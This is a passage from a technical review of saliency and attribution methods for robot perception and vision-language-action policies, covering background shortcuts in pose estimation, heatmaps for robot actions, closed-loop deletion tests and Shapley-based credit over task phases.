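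The Grad-CAM maps for the rotation varied by object. The map for the ape highlighted both the toy and the markers. The map for a can highlighted a large area that included neighbouring clutter, which had also stayed in place throughout the recording. The map for a bottle of glue highlighted the marker board and largely missed the bottle. I'd give the glue map less weight than the gradient maps of the ape because of the pooling.

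### Blacking out the markers

Govi and colleagues then used the true pose to locate the board's corners in each image and covered the markers with black. For each of the three objects, they compared a network trained on the original images with one trained on the blacked-out images, testing both networks on both kinds of image.

| Object | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on blacked-out | Trained on blacked-out, tested on blacked-out | Trained on blacked-out, tested on originals |
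|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 0.877 | 0.016 | 0.885 | 0.000 |
| Can | 0.985 | 0.032 | 0.992 | 0.167 |
| Glue | 1.000 | 0.303 | 1.000 | 0.408 |

Each score is the share of predicted poses that are correct. To judge a pose, the test places a 3D model of the object in the predicted and the true pose and averages the distance between corresponding points. The pose counts as correct if this average is less than a tenth of the object's diameter, or 1 cm for an object 10 cm across. For the glue, which looks nearly the same from two sides, the test instead averages the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other model. A glue bottle predicted back to front can therefore still pass, which probably explains part of the glue's higher scores.

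The collapse confirms the problem seen in the rotation maps. EfficientPose also failed to detect the ape in some of the blacked-out images, so detection depended on the background too, even though the label's map had looked clean. That map could miss this dependence because the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, and blacking out the board is a very large one. The scores don't separate these missed detections from wrong rotations or translations, so the fall from 0.877 to 0.016 doesn't measure the effect on rotation alone.

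The networks trained on blacked-out images were no better at ignoring the background. They scored as well as the original networks or slightly better on images like those they had trained on, but failed when the markers reappeared. Govi and colleagues suggest that the glue network had learned to use the edges of the black square. That seems very plausible, because they had placed each square according to the true pose, so its outline indicated the pose as precisely as the markers had.

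Govi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training without markers gives better results, based on the average of the two tests. This holds for the can (0.580 against 0.508) and the glue (0.704 against 0.652), but not for the ape (0.442 against 0.447).

### Markers, or any change of background?

The experiment shows beyond reasonable doubt that these networks depended on the background, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the markers. A large black shape is also an unfamiliar background, so a network that had never used the markers might still fail when such a shape appears around the object. The reverse test supports this concern, since uncovering the markers was just as damaging to networks that had never trained on them.

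One useful control would be to black out an equal area of background that contains no markers. A more informative one would be to turn the markers, say by 20°, without moving the object. If the predicted rotation changed with them, the network would be using the markers to estimate the pose. Petsiuk and colleagues did something similar when they moved their planted dots and watched the boxes change.

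Stillger, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *InCaRPose*, removed markers more cleanly by physically covering them. Their model estimates how a camera inside a car has moved, and their real test images contain markers. They recorded frames with the markers visible, covered the markers, then recorded more frames and reused the true poses from the first set. Unlike the edges of painted squares, the edges of the covers are not computed from the true pose. The model was trained only on synthetic images without markers, so it could not have learned to rely on them. The paper shows the model's predictions on sample images but gives no error figures for the covered frames.

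Some of the Grad-CAM maps for blacked-out images were blank. Govi and colleagues say this happened because setting the pixels to zero made the gradients zero too. I'm not convinced, because the gradient at a zero input isn't generally zero. For example, the slope of $f(x) = 3x$ at $x = 0$ is 3. Whatever the cause, a blank map here can't show that the network had stopped using the markers, and the missing heat on blacked-out markers is weak evidence that it had used them before.

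Govi and colleagues also judged the maps by eye, on a handful of images. They needed the markers' location in every image to black them out, so they could have computed the share of each map's heat that fell on the markers, across the whole dataset, and compared it with the share of the image the markers covered.

### Pixels that cannot change the pose

A saliency map for a rotation can also be wrong if it is computed from the network's raw output. Many pose networks output more numbers than a rotation needs, and a fixed formula, the decoder, converts them into a valid rotation. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) shows that a map computed before this conversion can highlight pixels that have no effect on the rotation.

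The simplest case is a network that outputs two numbers and a decoder that keeps only their direction. Suppose a patch of background changes the output from (3, 4) to (6, 8). The direction is the same, so the prediction is too. But the sum of the numbers has doubled from 7 to 14, and a map that explains the sum will highlight the patch. The remedy is to differentiate through the decoder. If $z$ is the raw output and $p = z / \lVert z \rVert$ its direction, then

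$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{\lVert z \rVert} \left( I - p p^{\top} \right)$$

which removes any change along $p$ itself. Bin Zaqy and Bent tested this on artificial images in which one half determined the direction and the other half only the length. For directions in three dimensions, Grad-CAM on the raw outputs put 72% of its heat on the irrelevant half, while the corrected version put almost none there. The two halves passed through separate parts of the network, however. When one network processed both, the difference between the methods nearly vanished.

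A second problem remains even if the decoder discards nothing. A rotation can change in three independent ways, and a single number can't capture all of them. If a marker raises one component of the rotation by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3, the sum of the components doesn't change and the marker gets no heat. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for Relative Pose Estimation of a Non-Cooperative Spacecraft* (2021), an early application of Grad-CAM to pose, has this limitation because it added the outputs for two viewing angles before computing the gradient. It found the heat on the spacecraft's central body.

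To measure the loss, Bin Zaqy and Bent deleted the highest-ranked pixels from photographs of everyday objects and recorded how much the predicted rotation changed. For a network that outputs six numbers, the average change was 48.9° when the map explained the sum of those numbers and 63.0° when it took account of every way the rotation could change. The advantage depended on the method, though, and they found no detectable difference between the two approaches when they used LayerCAM on a network with four outputs.

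Bin Zaqy and Bent suspect that discarded information also explains why Govi and colleagues had trouble choosing a feature map. This explanation doesn't fit EfficientPose, which describes a rotation by a vector of three numbers. The vector's direction gives the axis and its length gives the angle, so a decoder has nothing to discard. The second problem could still apply, because Govi and colleagues don't specify how they combined the gradients of the three components. If they summed the components first, as common software does by default, their maps may not show all of the background's influence.

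### Cropping first and varying the background

Govi and colleagues recommend networks that first detect the object and then estimate its pose from a crop. They also recommend training images with different backgrounds, lighting and views, and markers that look different from frame to frame. *A Pose Proposal and Refinement Network for Better Object Pose Estimation* (2020) had already varied the backgrounds of its Linemod training images by replacing them with random photographs.

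DOPER combines both remedies. Hadfield and colleagues start from rendered images with random backgrounds, lighting and distracting objects. The network detects the object in the full image, then cuts out a sharper crop and locates known points on the object. A geometric algorithm computes the pose from these points.

However, cropping makes the pose depend on the detector. Hadfield and colleagues also tested HccePose, another estimator that works on crops, on HANDAL, a dataset of objects that robots might handle. With the same pose models, it scored 33.2% using boxes from a general-purpose detector and 55.1% using boxes from DOPER, including a step that tried slightly shifted versions of each box. *MR6D* (2025), a benchmark for mobile robots, likewise found that pose accuracy depends on how well an earlier step outlines the object. If that step relies on the background, as EfficientPose's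 detection of the ape evidently did, cropping afterwards doesn't help.

The same weakness affects grasping without a full pose. In *Generative Grasp Detection and Estimation with Concept Learning-based Safety Criteria*, Farhad, Abuibaid and colleagues (2025) built a robot that detects a tool, crops the image and predicts a grasp from the crop. The grasp was unaffected when the detector confused a knife with a file, but they consider wrong bounding boxes and missed objects more likely to cause catastrophic failures. The robot succeeded in 81.4% of 70 attempts, not counting detector failures.

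Training on rendered images removes the markers but makes the results depend on the quality of the 3D models. Thalhammer and colleagues trained a network on renderings of the Linemod objects and tested it on three of them in HomebrewedDB, where the scene, lighting and camera differ. The share of correct poses fell from 70.2% on Linemod to 60.0% on HomebrewedDB for a drill, and from 59.5% to 44.4% for a phone. These drops are much smaller than those black squares caused in EfficientPose, although the objects and the changes differ. For a bench vise, the share fell from 78.6% to 10.9%, which they attribute to a poor 3D model. In their grasping trials, the robot picked up a mustard bottle ten times out of ten but a gelatine box only once, because the real box looked very different from its model.

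Newer methods can also estimate the pose of objects they have never trained on. By 2024, they were almost as accurate as methods trained on those objects, according to *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025). Such a method cannot have learned where a particular object sits among its markers, but it could still depend on the background in other ways. *SenseShift6D* (2025) points out that most widely used benchmarks don't systematically vary the lighting or camera settings, and it provides one that varies them physically.

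Attribution can help to find fragile cues before a robot is used in a new scene. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025) trains an image generator through a pose network to produce images containing the cues the network needs, which were mostly edges. A network trained only to output the pose relied on less detailed and less robust features than one that also had to locate points on the spacecraft, and it did poorly on images unlike its training data. This fits the Linemod result, since training a network only to output the right pose does not require it to derive that pose from the object.

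The choice of sensor can keep a grasp estimator from learning some shortcuts. *A Benchmarking Study of Vision-based Robotic Grasping Algorithms* (2025) compared grasp estimators on plain and textured backgrounds. Texture lowered the scores of the one estimator that used both colour and depth, and glare from the lighting also hurt its performance. The estimators that used only depth performed about the same on both backgrounds. A marker printed on a flat board has almost no depth, so a depth-only estimator has little chance to learn from it, although it could still learn to depend on the height of the table or the shape of nearby clutter.

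## Heatmaps for policies that output robot actions

An operator can compare the heatmap for a detector or pose estimator with the model's output on the screen, such as a label or a box. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that turns camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint state directly into movements, so it gives the operator no such output to check. If the arm starts towards the wrong part, the operator can't tell whether the model confused two parts, misjudged a distance or planned a detour around an obstacle. A heatmap might help distinguish these cases, but making one requires first choosing a number to represent the movement.

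### Turning a movement into one number

Evo-1, a small VLA, plans 50 actions at a time, and each action consists of several values. For such a plan, a saliency method can measure how much the whole plan changes when part of the image is hidden, or it can reduce the plan to one value and take the gradient of that value.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measured the whole change, for programs that play Atari video games. They blurred a small area around pixel $(i,j)$ and compared the program's scores for all possible actions, $\pi$, before and after:

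$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \left\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij}) \right\rVert^2$$

Two methods for VLAs use a gradient instead. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) takes the gradient of the sum of the model's squared action outputs. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the planned actions and projects this average onto its own direction, which gives the same gradient as using the average's length. Both numbers measure the size of the output and may not change when only its direction does.

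For example, suppose the planned movement is 3 cm forward and 4 cm to the left. Slightly changing one patch of the image turns the movement to 2.6 cm forward and 4.3 cm left, while changing another patch lengthens it to 3.3 cm and 4.4 cm. Both changes move the end point by 0.5 cm, so the formula above gives both patches a score of 0.125. But the sum of squares rises from 25 to only 25.25 for the turn, compared with 30.25 for the longer movement. As the changes get smaller, the turn's effect on the sum becomes negligible compared with the size of the change, so a gradient-based map of the sum gives the first patch no heat, even though approaching from the wrong direction makes the gripper miss the part just as moving too far does.

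### Stories about game-playing agents

Heatmaps of policies have a longer history in video games than in robotics, and the early results show that they need careful interpretation. Greydanus and colleagues studied a program that won over 95% of its games of Pong, often with a shot that its opponent could not return. They had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the program's own paddle. They concluded that the program had memorised a sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. However, the network has a memory and the method blurs only the current frame, so the ball's position may still have been available from earlier frames. Running the program against a different opponent would have tested their conclusion directly.

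In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) painted over each whole object in the game Ms. Pacman with the background colour. They scored the object by how much this lowered the program's estimate of its future reward for the chosen move. The score can be positive or negative, which distinguishes a ghost from a cherry. Forty people then watched short clips and judged whether a set of maps came from the clip they had just seen. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

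In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed the conclusions researchers had drawn from such maps. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about game-playing agents for which saliency maps were used as evidence. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further evidence. They then tested a popular explanation of how agents play Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Maps often highlight a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not move with the gap, even if they mirrored the ball and paddle too. The agent may still have aimed at some gaps, but the original map was not evidence of a general strategy. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing these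 by changing the game.

### From random noise to an action

Many recent VLAs produce actions by denoising. They start with random numbers and refine them over many steps into a smooth sequence of movements. Evo-1 does this in 32 steps. At each step, 50 action tokens, one for each planned action, take information from a context of 1,024 tokens that represent image patches and words, plus one token for the robot's state. Attention weights determine how much each action token takes from each context token, as in DETR-type detectors. The robot usually carries out the first 15 planned actions before the model processes new images and plans again.

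This structure causes two difficulties for older methods of tracing attention. Those methods assume that tokens exchange information within a single group, whereas here one group draws on another. They also assume that the model runs once, and here the attention weights change at every denoising step. GRAF-VLA deals with the repetition by defining a target that covers all $T$ steps:

$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left\lVert f_\theta(Z_t, C, t) \right\rVert^2$$

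Here $Z_t$ is the partly denoised plan, $C$ is the context and $f_\theta$ is the output of the action decoder, which does the denoising. The method treats each $Z_t$ as fixed, so it ignores any influence an image patch has through earlier steps. This lets a single backward pass compute the gradients for all 32 steps.

GRAF-VLA then multiplies each attention weight $A$ by its gradient $G$, which measures how much $\phi$ would change if the weight changed, and discards negative results:

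$$\Gamma = \mathrm{ReLU}(G \odot A)$$

This multiplication can reverse the ranking of two objects. Suppose an action token has an attention weight of 0.30 on a bottle and 0.10 on a bowl, with gradients of 0.1 for the bottle and 0.8 for the bowl. A map of attention alone ranks the bottle higher, but after the multiplication the bottle gets 0.03 and the bowl 0.08. As in Grad-CAM for rotations, however, the ReLU discards evidence that makes the outputs smaller.

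The method combines these values along two paths. One follows the exchange of information among image patches and words inside the language model, layer by layer. The other follows the flow from the context to the action tokens, averaged over the denoising steps. Each path gives every context token a relevance score, $r_{\text{lang}}$ or $r_{\text{act}}$. GRAF-VLA puts the two sets of scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean $\mu$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, then adds them:

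$$r = \beta\, \frac{r_{\text{lang}} - \mu_{\text{lang}}}{\sigma_{\text{lang}}} + (1-\beta)\, \frac{r_{\text{act}} - \mu_{\text{act}}}{\sigma_{\text{act}}}$$

Agrawal and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ and chose 0.9, so the path through the action decoder, the new part of the method, gets only a tenth of the weight. The other path still depends on the action through its gradients, but it averages over all tokens in the context, so it mostly shows which patches the other patches and words draw information from.

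### Separate scores for image, words and robot state

GRAF-VLA turns the combined scores into one heatmap per camera and a score for each word of the instruction. It scales the image scores and the word scores separately, so that each set adds up to 1. A high score for "bowl" therefore means only that the word mattered more than the other words. The word scores would still add up to 1 if the model ignored the instruction. To find out whether the instruction matters, someone would have to change it and see if the robot does something else.

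The robot's state gets its own scores, one for each of up to eight values such as the gripper's position. The method multiplies each value by its gradient to divide the relevance among them, then scales the result by the share of attention relevance that the state token received. Agrawal and colleagues report that one value dominated throughout in one benchmark, while in another the emphasis moved to the gripper late in the task. Their published formula can't produce such a pattern because it ends with a softmax over numbers between 0 and 1, which limits the highest score to 2.7 times the lowest. The plots probably show the scores before the softmax.

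### Hiding patches while the robot works

GRAF-VLA's evaluation is more demanding than the deletion and insertion tests for detectors because it includes a closed-loop test, in which each action the simulated robot takes changes the next image. Each time the policy made a new plan, the researchers recomputed the map, hid the highest-ranked patches and let the robot act on what remained. They hid patches inside the vision encoder by removing each patch's content but keeping its place in the image.

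They ran ten episodes per task on two simulated benchmarks. Meta-World has 50 short tasks, such as closing a tap, and uses one camera. The LIBERO tests covered 40 tabletop tasks and used two cameras, one of them on the robot's wrist. As baselines, the researchers used random patches and a ranking by attention alone, adapted from AGVP, a method for removing unneeded image tokens. One version of that ranking averaged attention over the early layers and the other over all layers. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task. If a ranking is good, this share should be low when the top patches are hidden and high when only those patches are kept.

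| Benchmark | Patches | Random | Attention, early layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Top 10% hidden | 65.8% | 35.4% | 43.6% | 18.8% |
| Meta-World | Top 30% hidden | 49.2% | 17.0% | 30.6% | 6.6% |
| Meta-World | Only top 10% kept | 7.0% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Meta-World | Only top 30% kept | 12.6% | 22.8% | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO | Top 10% hidden | 84.5% | 41.5% | 54.2% | 59.5% |
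| LIBERO | Top 30% hidden | 80.5% | 1.2% | 12.8% | 5.2% |
| LIBERO | Only top 30% kept | 4.8% | 56.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| LIBERO | Only top 70% kept | 80.0% | 80.8% | 78.2% | 86.0% |

On Meta-World, GRAF-VLA clearly found the patches that mattered most. With 500 episodes per figure, chance can't explain a gap as large as 18.8% versus 35.4%. On LIBERO, attention from the early layers did better when the researchers hid or kept a small share of the patches, and GRAF-VLA did better only when most of the image remained. The results for small shares are more relevant because operators look at the few hottest spots. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that with two cameras the policy may compensate for patches missing from one view. That may make the exact ranking less important, but it doesn't explain why attention alone did better.

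The table also shows that, on Meta-World, keeping the patches with the highest attention over all layers was no better than keeping random ones. The choice of layers can therefore determine whether a map of a policy's attention contains useful information.

### The one-step test favours a different map

Agrawal and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which the robot always acted on complete images. At each new plan, they computed what the model would have planned with some patches hidden and measured the distance between the two plans. On Meta-World, hiding the patches with the highest attention changed the plan slightly more than hiding GRAF-VLA's top patches, at every share from 20% to 80%. With 60% of the patches hidden, the distances were 22.07 for attention and 20.42 for GRAF-VLA. When the test kept the top patches and hid the rest, GRAF-VLA did better than attention at 20% but worse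 at larger shares.

On the same benchmark, the one-step test slightly favoured attention alone under masking, while the closed-loop test strongly favoured GRAF-VLA. One likely reason is that distance treats all changes to the plan alike. A different path through empty air can count for more than a shift of a few millimetres at the moment of grasping, though only the shift makes the robot fail. Each plan also contains 50 actions, but the robot carries out only 15 before it plans again. If the distance covers the whole plan, 70% of the actions it compares are never carried out.

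The one-step test also doesn't measure how errors accumulate in a closed loop. A Meta-World episode allows up to 400 steps, or about 27 plans. If hiding a patch shifts every plan by 2 mm in the same direction and nothing corrects the error, the arm ends up 54 mm off, whereas shifts in random directions add up to only about 10 mm. The one-step test gives both cases the same score. On LIBERO, hiding 80% of the patches changed the plan more than hiding all of them (6.74 against 6.49 for GRAF-VLA), so a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has lost more of the information it needs.

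However, the closed-loop comparison somewhat favors GRAF-VLA. Agrawal and colleagues chose its settings by its success rates in this same test, with 30% of the patches hidden or kept, using the same 50 Meta-World tasks but different random seeds. The attention ranking kept its published settings, which weighted the language model and the action decoder equally, while GRAF-VLA weighted them nine to one. Some of GRAF-VLA's lead may therefore come from tuning or from this weighting, rather than from the gradients to which the paper attributes it. Repeating the comparison with both methods tuned would settle this.

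### Hot corners and a bottle that nobody mentioned

In several episodes, GRAF-VLA's maps highlighted a corner of the image that contained nothing relevant to the task, which would puzzle an operator. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to a known property of vision transformers, the type of network that encodes the images. These networks store information about the whole scene in a few patches that have little content of their own. In the main text, they say the map "correctly assigns them importance". In the supplement, they add that the pixels in these patches don't matter for the action and that hiding them should have little effect.

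These statements are compatible if the map refers to tokens inside the model. The token at the corner's position may carry important information even though the corner of the table doesn't. But the method displays this result as heat on a photograph, which is misleading. An operator would reasonably suspect that the robot depends on whatever lies in that corner, and might clear it away for no benefit.

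Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their explanation directly. They support it with a Meta-World task in which the corners stayed cold, and suggest that the model doesn't need extra storage in such a simple scene. But the main text reports hot corners in closing a tap, a Meta-World task that is about as simple. Hiding only the corner patches would be an easy test, since the software already exists. If those patches turned out not to matter, that might also help explain GRAF-VLA's weaker results on LIBERO, because useless patches would take up places at the top of its ranking.

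The other puzzling map comes from a LIBERO task that instructed the robot to put the bowl on the plate. At the start, "bowl" was the highest-scoring word in the instruction, but most of the heat in both camera images was on a bottle. The heat moved to the rim of the bowl only as the arm approached, and the robot then placed the bowl on the plate. An operator who trusted the first map would have stopped a robot that was about to succeed. In another episode, the instruction named a bottle of salad dressing, but the early heat was on a can beside the basket.

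Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the bottle may have influenced the path as an obstacle. This is plausible, but Atrey and colleagues found researchers offering this kind of explanation without testing it. In a simulator, someone could move the bottle to the other side of the bowl and see whether the arm changes its path, or remove the bottle and see whether the path becomes straighter. If neither change affected the path, the heat on the bottle would be an error in the map.

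### Heatmaps as evidence of good grounding

Most robotics papers that show heatmaps use them to argue that a policy is well grounded, meaning that its actions depend on the relevant objects. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with examples of failure as well as success and displayed its attention over the camera images. They colour only the top 3% to 10% of the attention and report that it consistently falls on the object the robot is handling. This cut-off makes even a diffuse map look like a compact spot. The main text reports no test of whether the actions change when the object or the background is hidden.

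*Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of summarising image features for a policy. The method that passes on each feature's position instead of its strength had the cleanest-looking saliency maps on three short tasks. It also had the highest success rate on those tasks, at 90.0% compared with 81.1% for the next best. But on a harder task, hanging up a tool, it had the lowest success rate of the four, at 4.7%, because the low-resolution features were too coarse. The researchers judged the maps by eye, so the success rates are much better evidence for their conclusions.

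STAR changes how a trained VLA combines the results of its last layers, without further training. To see whether this made the model depend more on the target object, Zhao and colleagues painted over the object with the image's average colour and measured the relative change in the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes the action. As controls, they painted over the same number of scattered pixels or a background rectangle of similar size. They didn't use this intervention to test a heatmap.

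In a late layer of the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, hiding the object changed the hidden state by 5.6% without STAR and by 8.7% with it. These changes were 1.81 and 1.98 times the effect of the stronger control, respectively, so the control's effect must also have risen, from about 3.1% to 4.4%. Only a small part of the increase is therefore specific to the object, and the rest reflects greater sensitivity to any change in the image.

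Zhao and colleagues also found that with STAR, the share of attention on the target object stayed almost the same, although the hidden states and some of the robot's results changed. An operator who watched only the attention maps would have missed the difference. Gradient-based maps showed a larger share of heat on the object in all five groups of test tasks, but the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ rose in only two of those groups and fell slightly in the other three.

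### Training attention towards chosen regions

Some researchers make the attention maps part of the training. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, trained VLAs to match human gaze. Robot datasets rarely record where people look, so they used a network that predicts gaze from video. They added a penalty to the training that grows as the model's attention departs from the predicted gaze:

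$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, S)$$

Here $G$ is the distribution of gaze over the image patches, $S$ is the distribution of attention, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. On LIBERO, the average success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. The share of predicted gaze that fell on the ten patches the model attended to most rose from 19% to 51%.

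The higher success rate is a benefit, but the penalty trains the attention to match human gaze, so the closer match shows only that the maps are more plausible. The trained attention shows which patches the instruction's words draw on, and the action decoder may use those patches differently. When Pani and Yang made the penalty much stronger, success fell to 41.6%, so forcing attention towards human gaze can severely harm a policy.

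The gaze-trained policy kept its lead when the lighting changed, when noise was added to the camera images, and when one camera was blanked out. None of these tests hid the highlighted regions. A separate experiment came closer to doing so by training a policy on images that were sharp around the predicted gaze and less detailed elsewhere. On one group of LIBERO tasks, that policy succeeded 78.5% of the time, compared with 85.9% for an ordinary policy. The surroundings evidently contain information that a policy needs, even though a map of human gaze doesn't highlight them.

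Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, choose the regions by intervention instead of by human gaze. They first train a VLA in the usual way. Then they blur small regions of the image, or mask a whole camera view, and measure how much worse the model predicts the demonstrated action:

$$r(S) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}(I \text{ with } S \text{ blurred}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}(I)$$

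This is occlusion with action error as the quantity measured. It does not miss errors in direction, because a plan that points the wrong way has a larger error. A small network learns to predict these values from the unaltered image, and the researchers then train the VLA's attention to match that network's output.

Zhu and colleagues tested the retrained policy on a real robot with four high-precision tasks, including plugging in a 24-pin connector with less than 0.4 mm of clearance. The robot succeeded in 183 of 200 attempts, compared with 154 for the original policy. The share of attention on regions that people had marked as relevant rose from 16.3% to 35.7%. Since people chose those regions, this score again measures plausibility. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the blurring on the retrained policy to train it further. Comparing the blurring results with the policy's attention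 would have tested the new maps for faithfulness, but they reported only how well each of the two agreed with the human markings.

ActGaze also depends on what the original policy learned. If that policy located a socket by a sticker beside it, blurring the sticker would increase the error, and the training would direct more attention to the sticker. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such biases can persist through repeated rounds. Success rates in an unchanged scene would not reveal the problem, so tests in altered scenes are more informative. In a brick-assembly task with extra bricks scattered around the target, the retrained policy succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts and the original in 13. Under a strong lamp, both succeeded in 11.

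## Measuring what matters over a whole task instead of one frame

A heatmap for a single camera frame shows which regions affect the robot's next movement, but a different movement doesn't always change the result of the task. If the arm starts 2 cm too far to the left, the robot may use the next images to correct the error. But if it tilts a connector slightly while grasping it, nothing looks wrong until the connector fails to go in. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) illustrates the difference with a program that plans a route through a city. At a junction where both turns are equally good, the program turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. Removing the sign would change the turn without making the journey longer.

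### Low sensitivity now, failure later

An input that barely affects the next action can still determine whether the task succeeds. *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a study of VLAs that generate actions in a single step, tested a version of its policy without robot state as an input. On recorded demonstrations, this version predicted the arm's movements about as accurately as the full policy, with 0.93 to 1.03 times the error. But when it controlled a simulated robot on LIBERO, its success rate was 18.2% on tasks with different target objects, compared with 99.6% for the full policy, and 2.0% on long tasks, compared with 85.2%. The researchers restarted some of its failed runs from just before the grasp. The full policy completed 34 of 36, while the version without robot state completed 2.

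*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) shows one way a single-step measurement can understate an input's effect over a whole task. Its simulated policies get the object's position as a noisy reading, not as an image. People who demonstrate a task steer towards the object, so the arm's own position also indicates where the object is, and a policy trained on noisy readings learns to rely partly on that. In one set of policies, a change in the reading affected the next action only a quarter as much as in policies trained on clean readings. But during a whole run, the arm's position results from the policy's own earlier actions, so it carries earlier errors forward. When the reading was off by a constant 10 mm, all 15 policies that passed the study's checks followed the error more than their one-step sensitivity suggested, and 8 followed it almost completely. By analogy,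 an image region with low saliency in every frame could still pull the arm off target over a whole run.

Timing matters too. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated assembly task with one policy and switched to another for 10 steps. The switch had little effect while the arm was moving steadily, but noticeably lowered success when the arm was locating the base or joining the parts.

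Tests on real robots show a similar gap between how accurately a policy predicts actions and how often it succeeds, although they measured action error instead of saliency. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports 930 runs with a low-cost arm, in which the policy with the lowest error on unseen demonstrations succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. The arm usually never left its rest pose, a failure that demonstrations can't contain because the person always moves the arm. The policy's error was low partly because it predicted over a shorter period than the other policies. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 offline measures with the results of about 1,700 trials of grasping and inserting a network connector. Only five tracked the insertion rate, all within one family of policies, and none tracked how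 often the hand picked up the connector.

When Agrawal and colleagues tested saliency maps on Meta-World, which method did better depended on whether the test was one-step or closed-loop. The alternative is to compute the explanation itself from task success.

### Dividing a run into phases and inputs

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure how much a whole input, such as a camera or the instruction, matters over a task. According to *RICE* (2024), an earlier method called StateMask trains a second network to find moments when a program could act at random without changing its final reward. This identifies when a decision matters, but not which input it depends on.

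Kim and Park start from one successful run and divide it into phases wherever the robot's actions change clearly. For each action value, such as the gripper command, they compare the average before and after every possible boundary:

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}} \; \left| \bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_2 \right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of steps on each side of the boundary, and $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_2$ are the average values, scaled by how much that value varies over the run. Suppose the gripper command changes from −1 to 1 halfway through an 80-step run. The scaled averages differ by 2, so $C = \sqrt{20} \times 2 \approx 8.9$, which is above the threshold of 5. The method then moves the boundary to the nearest step at which the policy receives new observations, which it does every eight steps.

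Kim and Park pair each phase of a run with each of four inputs: a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the robot's state and the instruction. A run with five phases has 20 pairs. To measure the value of a set of pairs, they rerun the task in closed loop from the same starting position, keeping the inputs in those pairs and replacing the inputs in the others. They replace a camera image with the average image for that group of tasks, the robot's state with the average state, and the instruction with empty text.

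### Sharing the credit for success

To divide the credit, the method uses the Shapley value. It starts with every input replaced, restores the pairs one at a time in random order, and credits each pair with the change in success when it returns. The average over $L$ random orders is

$$\hat{\phi}_b = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bigl[ V(S_\ell \cup \{b\}) - V(S_\ell) \bigr]$$

where $S_\ell$ is the set of pairs restored before pair $b$ in order $\ell$, and $V$ is the success rate. The credits add up to the success rate with all inputs minus the rate with none.

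Credit can differ from apparent size. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two of them have a majority, so whichever party joins a coalition second decides the vote. Each party joins second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

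Suppose a robot picks up a part using its camera in an early phase and again in a late one. The credits alone can't show whether the robot needs both views or either one is enough.

| Result | Both views needed | Either view enough |
|---|---|---|
| Success with neither view | 0 | 0 |
| Success with the early view only | 0 | 1 |
| Success with the late view only | 0 | 1 |
| Success with both views | 1 | 1 |
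| Credit for each view | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in success when one view is replaced | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

If the robot needs both views, the view added back second gets all the credit. If either view is enough, the one added back first gets it all. Each view is added back first in half of the orders, so its average credit is 0.5 in both tasks.

The interaction term separates them. For an early pair $i$ and a late pair $j$, it compares their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

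$$I = V(S \cup \{i,j\}) - V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S \cup \{j\}) + V(S)$$

Kim and Park average this over many sets $S$ of other pairs. With no other pairs, the first task gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ and the second gives $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. A positive value means the inputs depend on each other, and a negative value usually means one can replace the other. An engineer who saw only the credits might add a backup camera for the second task, where one input can already serve as a backup for the other.

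### Thirty simulated tasks

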